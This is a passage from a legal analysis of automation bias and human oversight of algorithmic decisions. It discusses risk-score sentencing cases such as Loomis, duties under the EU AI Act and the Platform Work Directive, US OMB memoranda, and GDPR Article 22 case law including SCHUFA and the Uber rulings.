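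Law professor Danielle Citron's objection bears more directly on automation bias. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, quotes her as saying that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction". If she is right, a warning could make a judge doubt COMPAS without changing the sentence.

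The five cautions all concern the tool, and none mentions the judge's own tendency to defer to it, which point (b) of Article 14 covers. A judge could accept every criticism of COMPAS and still assume that she is immune to its influence. A court could easily add a sixth caution about automation bias, but evidence on whether it would change any sentences has to come from the experiments on warnings.

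### How a defender might reply

A court can fix some of these faults by rewording the cautions. The Wisconsin court said the list should be updated regularly as new data appeared. A revised version could give error rates for different groups and name the studies. Researchers can calculate those rates without knowing the secret formula by comparing scores with later arrests, as the Florida analysis did. But they cannot tell a judge whether the score is wrong about a particular defendant.

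This reply also depends on someone keeping the list current, and the court did not say who should. One caution may have been partly out of date from the start. The court described COMPAS as comparing defendants with a national sample, but a Wisconsin Department of Corrections staff notice, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), had taken effect almost six months earlier, on 25 January 2016. Its title suggests that the department was already introducing a local comparison group. The lack of a local validation study could still have been a problem, because norming changes the group a defendant is compared with but does not test whether the predictions come true.

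Besides receiving the cautions, judges must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. This requirement is probably a stronger safeguard than the cautions, because it gives an appeal court something to review and prevents a judge from justifying a sentence with the score alone. But the reasons may be less independent than they seem. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and Horne cited Loomis's history alongside the score. A judge in this position may think that two sources agree when both partly repeat the same arrests and convictions. The requirement also does not stop a judge from seeing the score first and finding reasons afterwards.

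Abrahamson would have gone further than the majority and required judges to evaluate on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. She acknowledged that this would take more of a judge's time, but it would at least require the judge to address the cautions, whereas the majority's rule allows a judge to receive them and never refer to them.

There is a little evidence that Wisconsin judges do not simply follow the scores. Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) used state corrections data and interviews in a thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, which found that COMPAS risk levels may not correspond to sentence length and took this as a sign that judges depart from them. The finding only slightly supports the warning, because judges are not supposed to set sentence length by the score and might have departed from it just as often before 2016. The decision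 between prison and probation, where Horne cited the score, could also follow a different pattern.

### Indiana, Kansas and Iowa

The Indiana Supreme Court had set similar limits six years earlier in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), but without ordering a warning. The trial judge had mentioned two high scores, one from the LSI-R, a general risk tool, and one from a screening test for substance dependence. The court held that such scores are neither aggravating nor mitigating circumstances and may not determine the length of a sentence, but may help a judge decide whether to suspend it or how to design probation. The court encouraged this use, citing research in favour of the tools, and trusted judges to give the scores appropriate weight.

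The Wisconsin and Indiana courts both told judges not to base the length of a sentence on a score, and both upheld the sentence before them because other evidence supported it. Only the Wisconsin court also required that judges be warned about the tool's weaknesses. The Indiana court had less reason to worry about secrecy, since it could describe the LSI-R's questions in some detail, including several that depend on a probation officer's opinion. It said that a judge might disagree with the officer, and gave this as one reason not to count the score as an aggravating factor.

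In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), an unpublished decision, the Kansas Court of Appeals held that Walls's lawyer was entitled to the full set of questions, answers and scores from the LSI-R assessment that rated Walls high-risk, though not to proprietary material, which Walls had not requested. Walls had received only the assessment's cover page. He thought the rating was wrong, since he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem. The rating mattered because state law allowed the judge to order a particular form of supervised probation only for people who scored at least moderate risk.

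Access to the answers can expose errors that a general caution cannot. If an officer had wrongly recorded a drug problem, Walls could spot the mistake and give the judge specific evidence against the score, as the employer's letter does in the benefits example. A warning that risk tools are imperfect would not reveal that mistake. Access helps less when the answers are all correct but the tool gives them the wrong weight, although a separate score for each question would reveal more than Loomis was able to see.

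In Iowa, the burden of challenging risk scores has fallen mostly on defence lawyers. In the Iowa Supreme Court case *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), Guise's plea agreement recommended a suspended sentence for burglary. One sentence in his presentence report said that a risk tool indicated he needed intensive supervision. The trial judge cited that risk level in rejecting the agreement and sentenced him to up to ten years in prison. Guise argued that due process required the judge to have information about the tool's limits, as in *Loomis*. The court did not decide the point because his lawyer had not objected at sentencing. Justice Brent Appel agreed with the result but called the argument "certainly not frivolous", and compared unexplained risk scores to the FBI's discredited practice of matching bullets without giving the statistics needed to interpret a match.

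In *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court held that risk assessments are, on their face, "pertinent information" that a judge may consider. Evan Headley had also argued that his judge did not know the tools' cautions and limitations. The court again declined to rule on that argument, because he had not objected at sentencing and the court would need more evidence about the tools. An Iowa defendant whose lawyer does not know the criticisms may therefore be sentenced by a judge who has not heard them either, whereas judges receive them automatically under the Wisconsin rule.

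More recent Iowa appeals have concerned how judges use their discretion. In March 2025 the Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld the sentence of Ryan Allen, who objected that his risk assessment counted him as unemployed although he now had a job in prison. In *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), which the same court decided a month earlier, Sheets argued that the trial judge had failed to recognise any discretion to consider the risk information. The court upheld his convictions but sent the case back for resentencing.

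## Duties to train and equip the people who oversee AI

A Wisconsin judge who receives the five cautions about COMPAS already has legal training, the power to disregard the score and a duty to explain the sentence. Most overseers have far less. The benefits officer could understand automation bias and still suspend the wrong person's payments because she cannot interpret a payroll record, has no time to read one or needs her manager's approval to reject a flag.

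The second position on automation bias is therefore that organisations must equip overseers as well as inform them. Besides lighter workloads, Laux and Ruschemeier mention making teams more diverse and testing people's susceptibility to bias before selecting them. These measures cost more than a warning and may not work, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that even experts grow complacent. But even an alert overseer cannot correct the system if she lacks the skill or the power to do so.

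### Article 26(2), word by word

Under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must "assign" human oversight to "natural persons". These people need the "necessary" competence, training and authority, and the deployer must also give them the support they need. The Act does not define these terms, so their meaning has to come from ordinary usage and the rest of the Act.

To "assign" oversight, a deployer has to give the job to particular people. An agency that tells its whole staff to use their judgement has probably not done this. "Natural persons" are human beings, as opposed to companies, so a second AI system that checks the first cannot satisfy this duty, though it may be useful.

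The word "necessary" makes the standard depend on the task. An officer who checks a software finding that a signature is missing needs less expertise than one who checks an accusation of fraud. This flexibility is sensible for a law that covers so many kinds of system, but it makes the minimum requirement hard to identify.

Competence and training are separate requirements under the Act, so a certificate of attendance should not be enough. An officer may complete the course and still be unable to recognise a wrong flag. Training is also needed for highly competent staff, such as an experienced fraud investigator who may not know what this software misses.

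"Authority" must at least include the power to override the system's output, since Article 14 expects overseers to be able to do so. But overseers can have this power and still be discouraged from using it. If a manager reviews every flag that an officer rejects and none that she accepts, each rejection makes more work for the officer and exposes her to criticism, so she has a good reason to accept doubtful flags.

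"Support" is the vaguest of the four. It could include technical help, access to the underlying files and backing from management. The Act does not mention time or caseloads here, but an overseer who has no time to read the file hardly has the necessary support. Article 26(3) preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities for the purpose of implementing the provider's oversight measures. This probably lets the agency choose how to give overseers that time, without excusing it from doing so.

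### Whether deployers must address automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers, too, must address automation bias. Their argument depends on the word "necessary" in the requirement that overseers have the necessary competence and support. What an overseer needs depends on her tasks, which Article 14 describes. Those tasks include remaining aware of automation bias, so they argue that the deployer has to help her do so.

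Articles 26(1) and 26(3) strengthen the link. The first requires deployers to use a system according to its instructions, and the second refers to the oversight measures that the provider indicates. If the software company's instructions limit an officer to twenty flagged files a day, the agency can't easily treat the limit as optional. But the argument has to rest on Article 26(2) alone if the instructions don't cover automation bias.

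Laux and Ruschemeier's reading that Article 26(2) covers automation bias is more convincing, because someone who habitually accepts the software's output is not competent to oversee it, even if she knows the software well. If the article did not cover automation bias, the agency could teach officers how to operate the software without discussing when to doubt it.

### AI literacy: the duty of 2024

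Article 4 of the AI Act covers many more people. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, and extends to contractors and others who use a system on their behalf. It concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition does not mention automation bias, but over-reliance is surely among the risks.

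The original Article 4, adopted in 2024, required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They had to consider people's existing knowledge and experience, the context in which they would use the system, and the people on whom they would use it. The duty applied from 2 February 2025.

The main official guidance was the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* summarises the Commission's minimum expectations. An organisation had to give its staff a general understanding of AI, consider whether it was a provider or a deployer, take account of the risks of its particular systems, and base its training on those factors. Internal records were sufficient, so it did not need to issue certificates.

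According to the law firm CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, organisations using high-risk systems, for example in recruitment, had to provide fuller training specific to the context under the guidance. User manuals and automated prompts were unlikely to be enough. A banner telling officers not to rely on the software automatically would therefore probably have failed the old Article 4, even if it satisfied the narrowest reading of Article 14.

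### The replacement of July 2026

In *AI Literacy* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected national market surveillance authorities to enforce the AI literacy duty in Article 4 from 2 August 2026. The EU replaced that duty six days earlier. Since 27 July 2026, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

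The European Parliament and Council gave their reasons in a recital to the amending regulation. They wrote that stakeholders' experience had shown that a strict duty was unsuitable for some types of providers and deployers, and that data indicated an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller businesses. They added that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible sanctions.

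The point about small businesses has some merit. The old duty applied to a bakery that used a chatbot to write its menus, and a cautious owner might have paid a consultant to find out what "sufficient" meant. But the old text took account of context, so the bakery probably had to do very little. The last reason is weaker, because the legal duty is needed for organisations that don't treat literacy as a priority, and the others will train their staff under either version.

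The critics had been responding to a more drastic proposal. In November 2025, the Commission suggested replacing businesses' duty with one on itself and the member states to encourage organisations to develop AI literacy. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended keeping a duty on providers and deployers (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). A good practical argument for this is that a public course can explain how AI works in general, but only the benefits agency knows which software its officers use and which mistakes that software tends to make.

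The final text is a compromise in which businesses keep a weaker duty and the Commission and the member states must support them. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the result as a pragmatic recalibration. AI Campus is a German training platform, so it had an interest in AI literacy remaining compulsory.

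The new duty is weaker mainly because it drops the phrase "a sufficient level", which gave the measures a target. The disclaimer about individuals changes less than it appears to, because the old duty already required only an organisation's best efforts. An authority could previously ask whether officers knew enough for their work and, if not, whether the agency had done its best. It can now ask only whether the agency took measures that support literacy and suit its staff and context. A generic video for everyone from the receptionist to the fraud team might still fail that test, but a modest course designed for the fraud team would probably pass even if the officers learned little from it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reads the new text similarly, advising that organisations will in practice document their training without having to certify anyone's competence.

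### Why Article 26(2) survives the change

The disclaimer in Article 4 covers only that article's obligation. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows that the amending regulation did not change Article 26(2), and Lewis Silkin notes that deployers of high-risk systems still have to meet its more specific requirements.

Article 4 concerns the measures an organisation takes, while Article 26(2) requires the person it assigns to oversight to actually have the necessary competence. If the agency gives an officer an excellent course and she still cannot tell a plausible flag from a wrong one, it has complied with Article 4 but would breach Article 26(2) by making her the overseer. Recital 91 of the Act includes an adequate level of AI literacy in the competence that overseers should have. In effect, the requirement of a sufficient level of AI literacy, which legislators removed for staff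 in general, still applies to overseers of high-risk systems.

Article 26(2) will not apply to hiring, credit or benefits systems until December 2027 at the earliest, whereas the weaker Article 4 already applies. Of the two duties, only Article 4 will apply to systems outside the high-risk category, such as some programs that summarise correspondence, so the 2026 change matters most for the people who use those systems.

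### Protecting overseers who disagree

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Article 26(2). It covers digital labour platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing companies, which often use software to allocate jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. Its Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee these systems effectively. The overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, expressly including authority to override automated decisions. The Directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

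The AI Act has no equivalent protection, although an overseer's own interests can be a strong reason to defer. For example, a delivery company's software might recommend suspending a courier for fraud. If the supervisor keeps the courier on and the fraud turns out to be real, the mistake will clearly be the supervisor's. If the supervisor accepts a wrong recommendation, some of the blame will fall on the software. A supervisor who defers for this reason may not have overestimated the software, so training on automation bias would not help, but job security might.

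Despite this protection, a platform can still assess how well its overseers work, and an overseer it dismisses after a run of overrides may have trouble showing that the overrides were the reason. The Directive also does not mention automation bias, so it does little to help an overseer who feels free to disagree but never thinks to.

Article 10 adds two safeguards that do not depend on an overseer's courage. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, and must involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repetition, which may mean changing or abandoning the system. Periodic reviews can reveal patterns that no single overseer would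 see, such as repeated wrongful suspensions of couriers in one district.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, a year before Article 26(2) first applies to high-risk systems. If a state misses that deadline, workers and overseers generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. States could also extend similar protection to other workplaces, since Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows national laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI.

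### Two American memoranda

The United States took a different approach for its federal agencies, emphasizing repeated training in the particular system. In March 2024, under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required agencies using AI that affected people's safety or rights to train and assess the AI's operators so that they could interpret and act on its output. The training also had to help them "combat any human-machine teaming issues (such as automation bias)".

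This wording is stronger than Article 14(4)(b), because an agency that has to combat automation bias must try to reduce it, while a provider can arguably satisfy the European provision by telling people about it. The memorandum also put the duty on the organisation that employed the operators and controlled their work.

The mention of automation bias did not survive. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The two training clauses are otherwise similar:

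| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Purpose of training | Interpret and act on output, combat problems such as automation bias, manage risks | Interpret and act on output, manage associated risks |
| Frequency | Periodic, as the agency determines | Periodic, as the agency determines |
| Content | Specific to the system and its use | Specific to the system and its use |

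An agency could still treat automation bias as one of the "associated risks". Elsewhere, M-25-21 defines the risks of using AI to include those that arise whether or not decision-makers know how much the AI influenced them, which describes much of the problem without naming it. But an agency that wants a short training course can leave automation bias out more easily than before. The training clause fits well with an assessment quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* that the new policy left out some important things but overlapped with the old one more than expected.

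Both memoranda allow an agency's chief AI officer to waive requirements, including training, if complying would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Article 26(2) has no such waiver. M-25-21 states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a job applicant cannot rely on it to challenge a decision by an untrained operator. Agencies, however, had a year to document their compliance. Unless they have a waiver, they must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices.

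### A programme for one hiring tool

Suppose a European retailer buys a new tool that ranks applicants for store manager jobs, and a recruiter uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. Once Article 26(2) applies, the retailer will need to show that the recruiter is equipped to oversee the tool. The Act does not prescribe a syllabus, but its wording suggests what a good training programme would contain.

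The retailer would start with the provider's instructions, which should describe the tool's limitations and any oversight measures the retailer has to take. If the tool is less accurate for people with foreign qualifications, for example, the recruiter needs to know that before reading applications. The retailer would then name the recruiter as overseer and a trained substitute to cover holidays and illness.

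The retailer would also test whether the recruiter can do the job. It might give the recruiter twenty old applications, with some deliberately ranked wrongly, and ask them to find the errors. The errors should place some weak candidates near the top and some strong ones near the bottom. The test should also include plenty of correct rankings, since a recruiter who marked every ranking as wrong would otherwise get full marks. This would show whether the recruiter can recognise the mistakes that matter in this job, but it would not diagnose automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it an open question whether standardised tests for the bias will become available.

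The training would use the retailer's own vacancies and explain both over-reliance and under-reliance. It should also cover unfair patterns that appear only when applications are compared. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider treats a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. With so few applicants, one more interview for a woman would make the rates equal. The recruiter needs to know how to spot such a result and whom to ask about it, because the provider's threshold does not determine whether the selection was lawful. A colleague who knows discrimination law would be part of the "necessary support".

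The recruiter's time would be the largest expense. If a vacancy attracts 200 applications and each takes five minutes to read, reading them all takes almost 17 hours. A retailer that pays for four hours can have 48 of them read. If the recruiter reads the 48 highest-ranked, nobody will see the strong applicants the tool wrongly ranked at the bottom. The recruiter could instead read the top 20 and a random 28 of the remaining 180. This would still miss most individual errors, but over several vacancies it could show that the tool regularly undervalues a certain kind of candidate.

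The recruiter would need written authority to interview a low-ranked candidate, reject a high-ranked one, or set the ranking aside for a whole vacancy without a manager's approval. If managers review overrides, they should review a sample of decisions that followed the ranking in the same way. The retailer could also promise not to penalise recruiters for overriding in good faith, as the Platform Work Directive requires of platforms. The AI Act does not require this promise, but it would take little effort and make the recruiter's authority more credible.

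Other people who use the ranking also need some training. Article 4 already covers a store manager who sees the scores before an interview and an outside recruitment agency that operates the tool for the retailer. A shorter course may be enough for them if it suits their role. The retailer should keep internal records of who took which course and what it covered. Article 26(6) will also require it to keep any of the tool's logs that it controls for at least six months.

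Finally, the retailer has to repeat the training when the tool changes. M-24-10 expressly required agencies to update or repeat their safeguards when a significant modification made earlier training inaccurate. If an update fixes the problem with foreign qualifications, a recruiter who still distrusts those scores will reject correct rankings.

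## When a human's part in a decision counts: the GDPR test

In the hiring example, the retailer's recruiter could be capable, well trained and fully authorized, and still interview the top ten names on every list without opening an application. Duties to warn and train overseers mostly concern what happens before a decision. Supporters of the third position want the legal test to depend on what the person actually did. If they made no real contribution, the decision counts as solely automated, however much they knew about automation bias.

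This test is easier to check because a regulator can find out which documents an officer opened, how long she had and whether she ever changed a result, whereas it is very hard to establish whether she was aware of her own tendency to defer. The organisation must either pay for a real review or admit that it automates the decision and accept the legal limits on doing so, since paying someone merely to sign does not free it from those limits.

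The main law of this kind is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Unlike Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, it already covers hiring, credit and benefits decisions.

### The parts of Article 22

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example by predicting whether they will repay a loan. The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

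A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an agency refuses a social benefit. Suspending payments, as in the benefits example, would qualify. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define, but a recital gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A controller that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A benefits agency would normally need a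 statute, because it has no contract with the claimant, and someone who needs the money has little freedom to refuse consent.

Automation bias can therefore undermine Article 22 at two points. An officer who defers to the software may make it look as if a human made the original decision. If the agency admits that the decision was automated and the claimant asks for human intervention, the person who reviews her case may defer to the same output.

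### More than a token gesture

One signature would be enough to avoid Article 22 if "solely" were read literally. Bygrave had rejected that reading of the 1995 Directive, and the Article 29 Working Party, a group of data protection authorities, took much the same view in guidelines it revised in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines that May.

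Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities added that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

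Article 26(2) of the AI Act also requires authority and competence. The requirement to consider all the relevant data goes further because it concerns the reviewer's conduct in the particular case. The benefits officer who never read the employer's letter would fail it, however well trained she was. Such a failure corresponds closely to an error of commission. This is probably the human-oversight rule that comes closest to prohibiting automation bias, although the guidelines do not describe it that way.

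The example of fabricated involvement concerns an employee who applies profiles "routinely", which leaves unclear whether Article 22 covers a single decision that nobody reviewed. Suppose an officer reads 99 files carefully, then approves the hundredth flag without reading the file. The hundredth claimant received no more human attention than if the officer approved every flag unread. She should be protected on the wording of the article, which applies to a particular decision. But it would be hard to prove that nobody reviewed her file, since everything about the office would suggest that its reviews were real.

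More recent guidance focuses more on working conditions. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued guidance on meaningful human intervention that treats time pressure and unclear interfaces as threats to a reviewer's real influence. In a September 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, questioned the assumption that adding a person makes a system safe and warned that nominal oversight can create false confidence. Neither document binds courts, but both bring the GDPR test closer to the research on the causes of automation bias.

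### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in the SCHUFA case, on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations and supplies it to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it had made no decision about her, because the lender decides whether to lend.

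The Court disagreed and gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include calculating a probability. The calculation was automated, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

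The main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If the lender alone made a decision, the agency could describe its score as only preparation, and the applicant would have no right to information from the agency about automated decision-making. She could ask the lender, but lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores. An organisation could then avoid Article 22 by buying its automated judgements from someone else.

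The ruling greatly weakens SCHUFA's reliance on the presence of a human at the bank, but the Court did not define "draws strongly". The German finding about refusals concerned outcomes across many cases, whereas the 2018 guidelines concern what a reviewer does in a single case. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same person. The Court also left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised this kind of scoring, so a score that counts as a decision may still be lawful.

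### Drivers and jobseekers

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments on ride-hailing platforms. One concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that the software only raised suspicions, that a specialist team in Kraków investigated them, and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

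The appeal court found that the human involvement in Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Uber lost largely for lack of evidence, so other controllers that claim their reviews are real can expect to have to produce evidence about their reviewers. The case also shows that having two people approve a decision proves little if neither hears from the person affected.

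The other two judgments concerned access to information about how Uber and its competitor Ola managed drivers. Ola had to explain its use of fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. The court also treated some automated allocation and pricing of rides as significant enough for Article 22, because it affects what drivers earn. Each of these decisions is small, and no company could have an employee consider every ride, so if Article 22 covers them, the platform needs to rely on one of the exceptions.

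The Dutch authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, in August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the authority found that the systems had also permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French authority, worked on the case and reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention".

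Uber has appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies it ever automated permanent deactivations and considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and leaves out drivers whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud. If the finding of no human intervention survives the appeal, the case will show that breaches of Article 22 can lead to very large fines, but it will give little guidance on how much human involvement is enough. The 2023 judgment is more useful on that question because people had taken some part in the decisions in that case.

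The Austrian litigation involved a public authority and a more plausible human role. The employment service, AMS, had developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as age, sex, education and work history. The system sorted people into high-, medium- and low-chance groups, and AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group. Counsellors would see the result and could change it.

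In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system with effect from the start of 2021. It considered the legal basis inadequate and worried that counsellors might routinely adopt the computed category. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, reasoning that the counsellors had the final say and that AMS had instructed them not to accept the results unquestioningly. This is essentially the argument for the first two positions on automation bias, that the counsellors knew about the danger and had the power to disagree.

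Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, and sent the case back. It held that a counsellor's final say was not enough to exclude Article 22 if the computed chances largely determined her decision, and that the lower court had not properly established whether they did. Instructions and training may help show that counsellors exercise independent judgement, but they cannot replace evidence of what counsellors actually do.

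### Explaining the result

A person can contest an automated decision only if she has some idea of how the controller reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, invoked trade secrecy and gave her too little information to understand the result.

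The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

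Suppose an applicant is refused and learns that a bill recorded as unpaid lowered her score from 70 to 40. She has a receipt showing that she paid it, so she can now give a reviewer specific evidence. If the reviewer confirms the refusal without mentioning the receipt, it will be hard to argue that he considered all the relevant data.

### A clerk who refuses nearly every low score

Suppose a bank buys scores from a credit agency. A clerk at the bank has written authority to approve any application, whatever the score. She handles 500 low-scoring applications a year and refuses all but ten. One of the refused applicants complains that a computer made the decision.

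The refusal is clearly a decision, and refusing credit will usually affect the applicant significantly enough for Article 22. The dispute is therefore about whether the decision was solely automated. The clerk's written authority helps the bank only if she can use it in practice. That is doubtful if she needs a meeting with the head of lending to approve an applicant with a low score but not to refuse one.

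A competent reviewer must understand the credit score as well as lending. Even an experienced lender may not know that the agency's data is often out of date for people who have recently moved to the country.

The bank's records will probably matter most. They might show that she spent 20 minutes on each application she approved and 40 seconds on each one she refused. In that case she seems to have taken a real part in the ten approvals but done little more than read the score in the 490 refusals. Citing the ten approvals as proof that she is independent would not help the bank, because the complaint concerns a refusal. Reading all 500 files for 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, which the bank may consider too expensive but can hardly call impossible.

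The records might instead show that she read the payslips and bank statements in every file, noted her reasons, and refused 490 applicants who could not afford the loan. Her refusals would then probably not be solely automated. A refusal rate of 98% is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that she deferred to the score, since a good clerk should agree with a good score most of the time.

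Even when the clerk is careful, the credit agency's legal position is not fully settled. A refusal follows a low score in almost every case, much as it did in SCHUFA. The bank therefore draws strongly on the score if the test is statistical, but not if it is causal, because the clerk would have refused most of these people without seeing any score. The causal reading fits the words better, since drawing on something means using it. But the agency rarely knows how carefully each bank's clerks read their files, and it would be odd if its legal duties varied from bank to bank. The Court of Justice will probably have to address this eventually.

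If the refusal was solely automated, the bank needs an exception. It might argue that automation was necessary for the loan contract, but the 2018 guidelines interpret necessity narrowly and exclude cases where a less intrusive method would be equally effective. They accept that routine human involvement may be impractical for an exceptional volume of cases, such as tens of thousands of job applications. A bank with 500 files and a clerk who could read them has a weaker argument. It could instead ask for explicit consent, which must be freely given.

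Whether the bank relies on contract or consent, it must give the applicant a human review if she asks for one. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority to change the result and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds, so another 40-second check by the same clerk would not be enough.

### Deference that passes the test

The GDPR test is better at identifying overseers who do nothing than conscientious ones who are too easily persuaded. An officer could read the employer's letter, notice that it explains the mismatch, and still assume that the software must be relying on information she doesn't have. She has considered all the relevant data and used her own judgement, even though she used it badly. Her decision would probably fall outside Article 22 even though automation bias caused it. The same is true of a judge who shifts a sentence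 towards a risk score without noticing.

If the human's involvement only just meets the test, the person affected still loses her Article 22 rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, although she keeps her other data protection rights. An organisation therefore has an incentive to provide only as much human involvement as a court will require. This may still be better than no involvement, but a claimant might reasonably prefer a fully automated decision followed by a thorough human review to a hurried human decision with no special right of review.

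Errors of omission, such as an underpayment that nobody notices, fit the test badly. The claimant could argue that each payment at the wrong rate is a decision about her, but she would first have to discover the mistake.

Defenders of Article 22 can reply that it is meant to prevent an institution from claiming that a person decided when nobody did, not to guarantee good decisions. On that view, subtle deference should be addressed through training, design and ordinary appeals. This is a fair account of the article, but it means the third position cannot replace the other two.

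### Why compliance with the AI Act is not enough

A bank could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 concerns how a provider designs a system, and Article 26 concerns whom a deployer assigns to oversee it. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the bank decided on a particular applicant.

The AI Act also allows oversight without a human considering each case. An overseer might monitor a lending system from a dashboard, check a sample of its refusals each week and stop it if the error rate rises. That could be effective oversight of the system, and it might prevent more mistakes than having a clerk look at each file for 40 seconds. But if an applicant's file was not in the sample, no human took part in the decision.

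Legislators intended the AI Act and the GDPR to apply together. Article 2(7) of the AI Act preserves the GDPR, and a recital confirms that people keep their rights concerning solely automated decisions. According to another recital, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other legislation. Compliance with the AI Act may still provide evidence for the GDPR test. Logs, training records and a sensible caseload can help a bank show that its clerk took a real part in a decision, provided they reflect what she actually does.

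Conversely, a decision in which a human takes a real part falls outside Article 22, but the system behind it can still be high-risk under the AI Act. In some of these cases, Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain significant decisions, even when a person made the final choice. The careful clerk's applicants might therefore have a right to an explanation even though Article 22's special protections don't apply to them.

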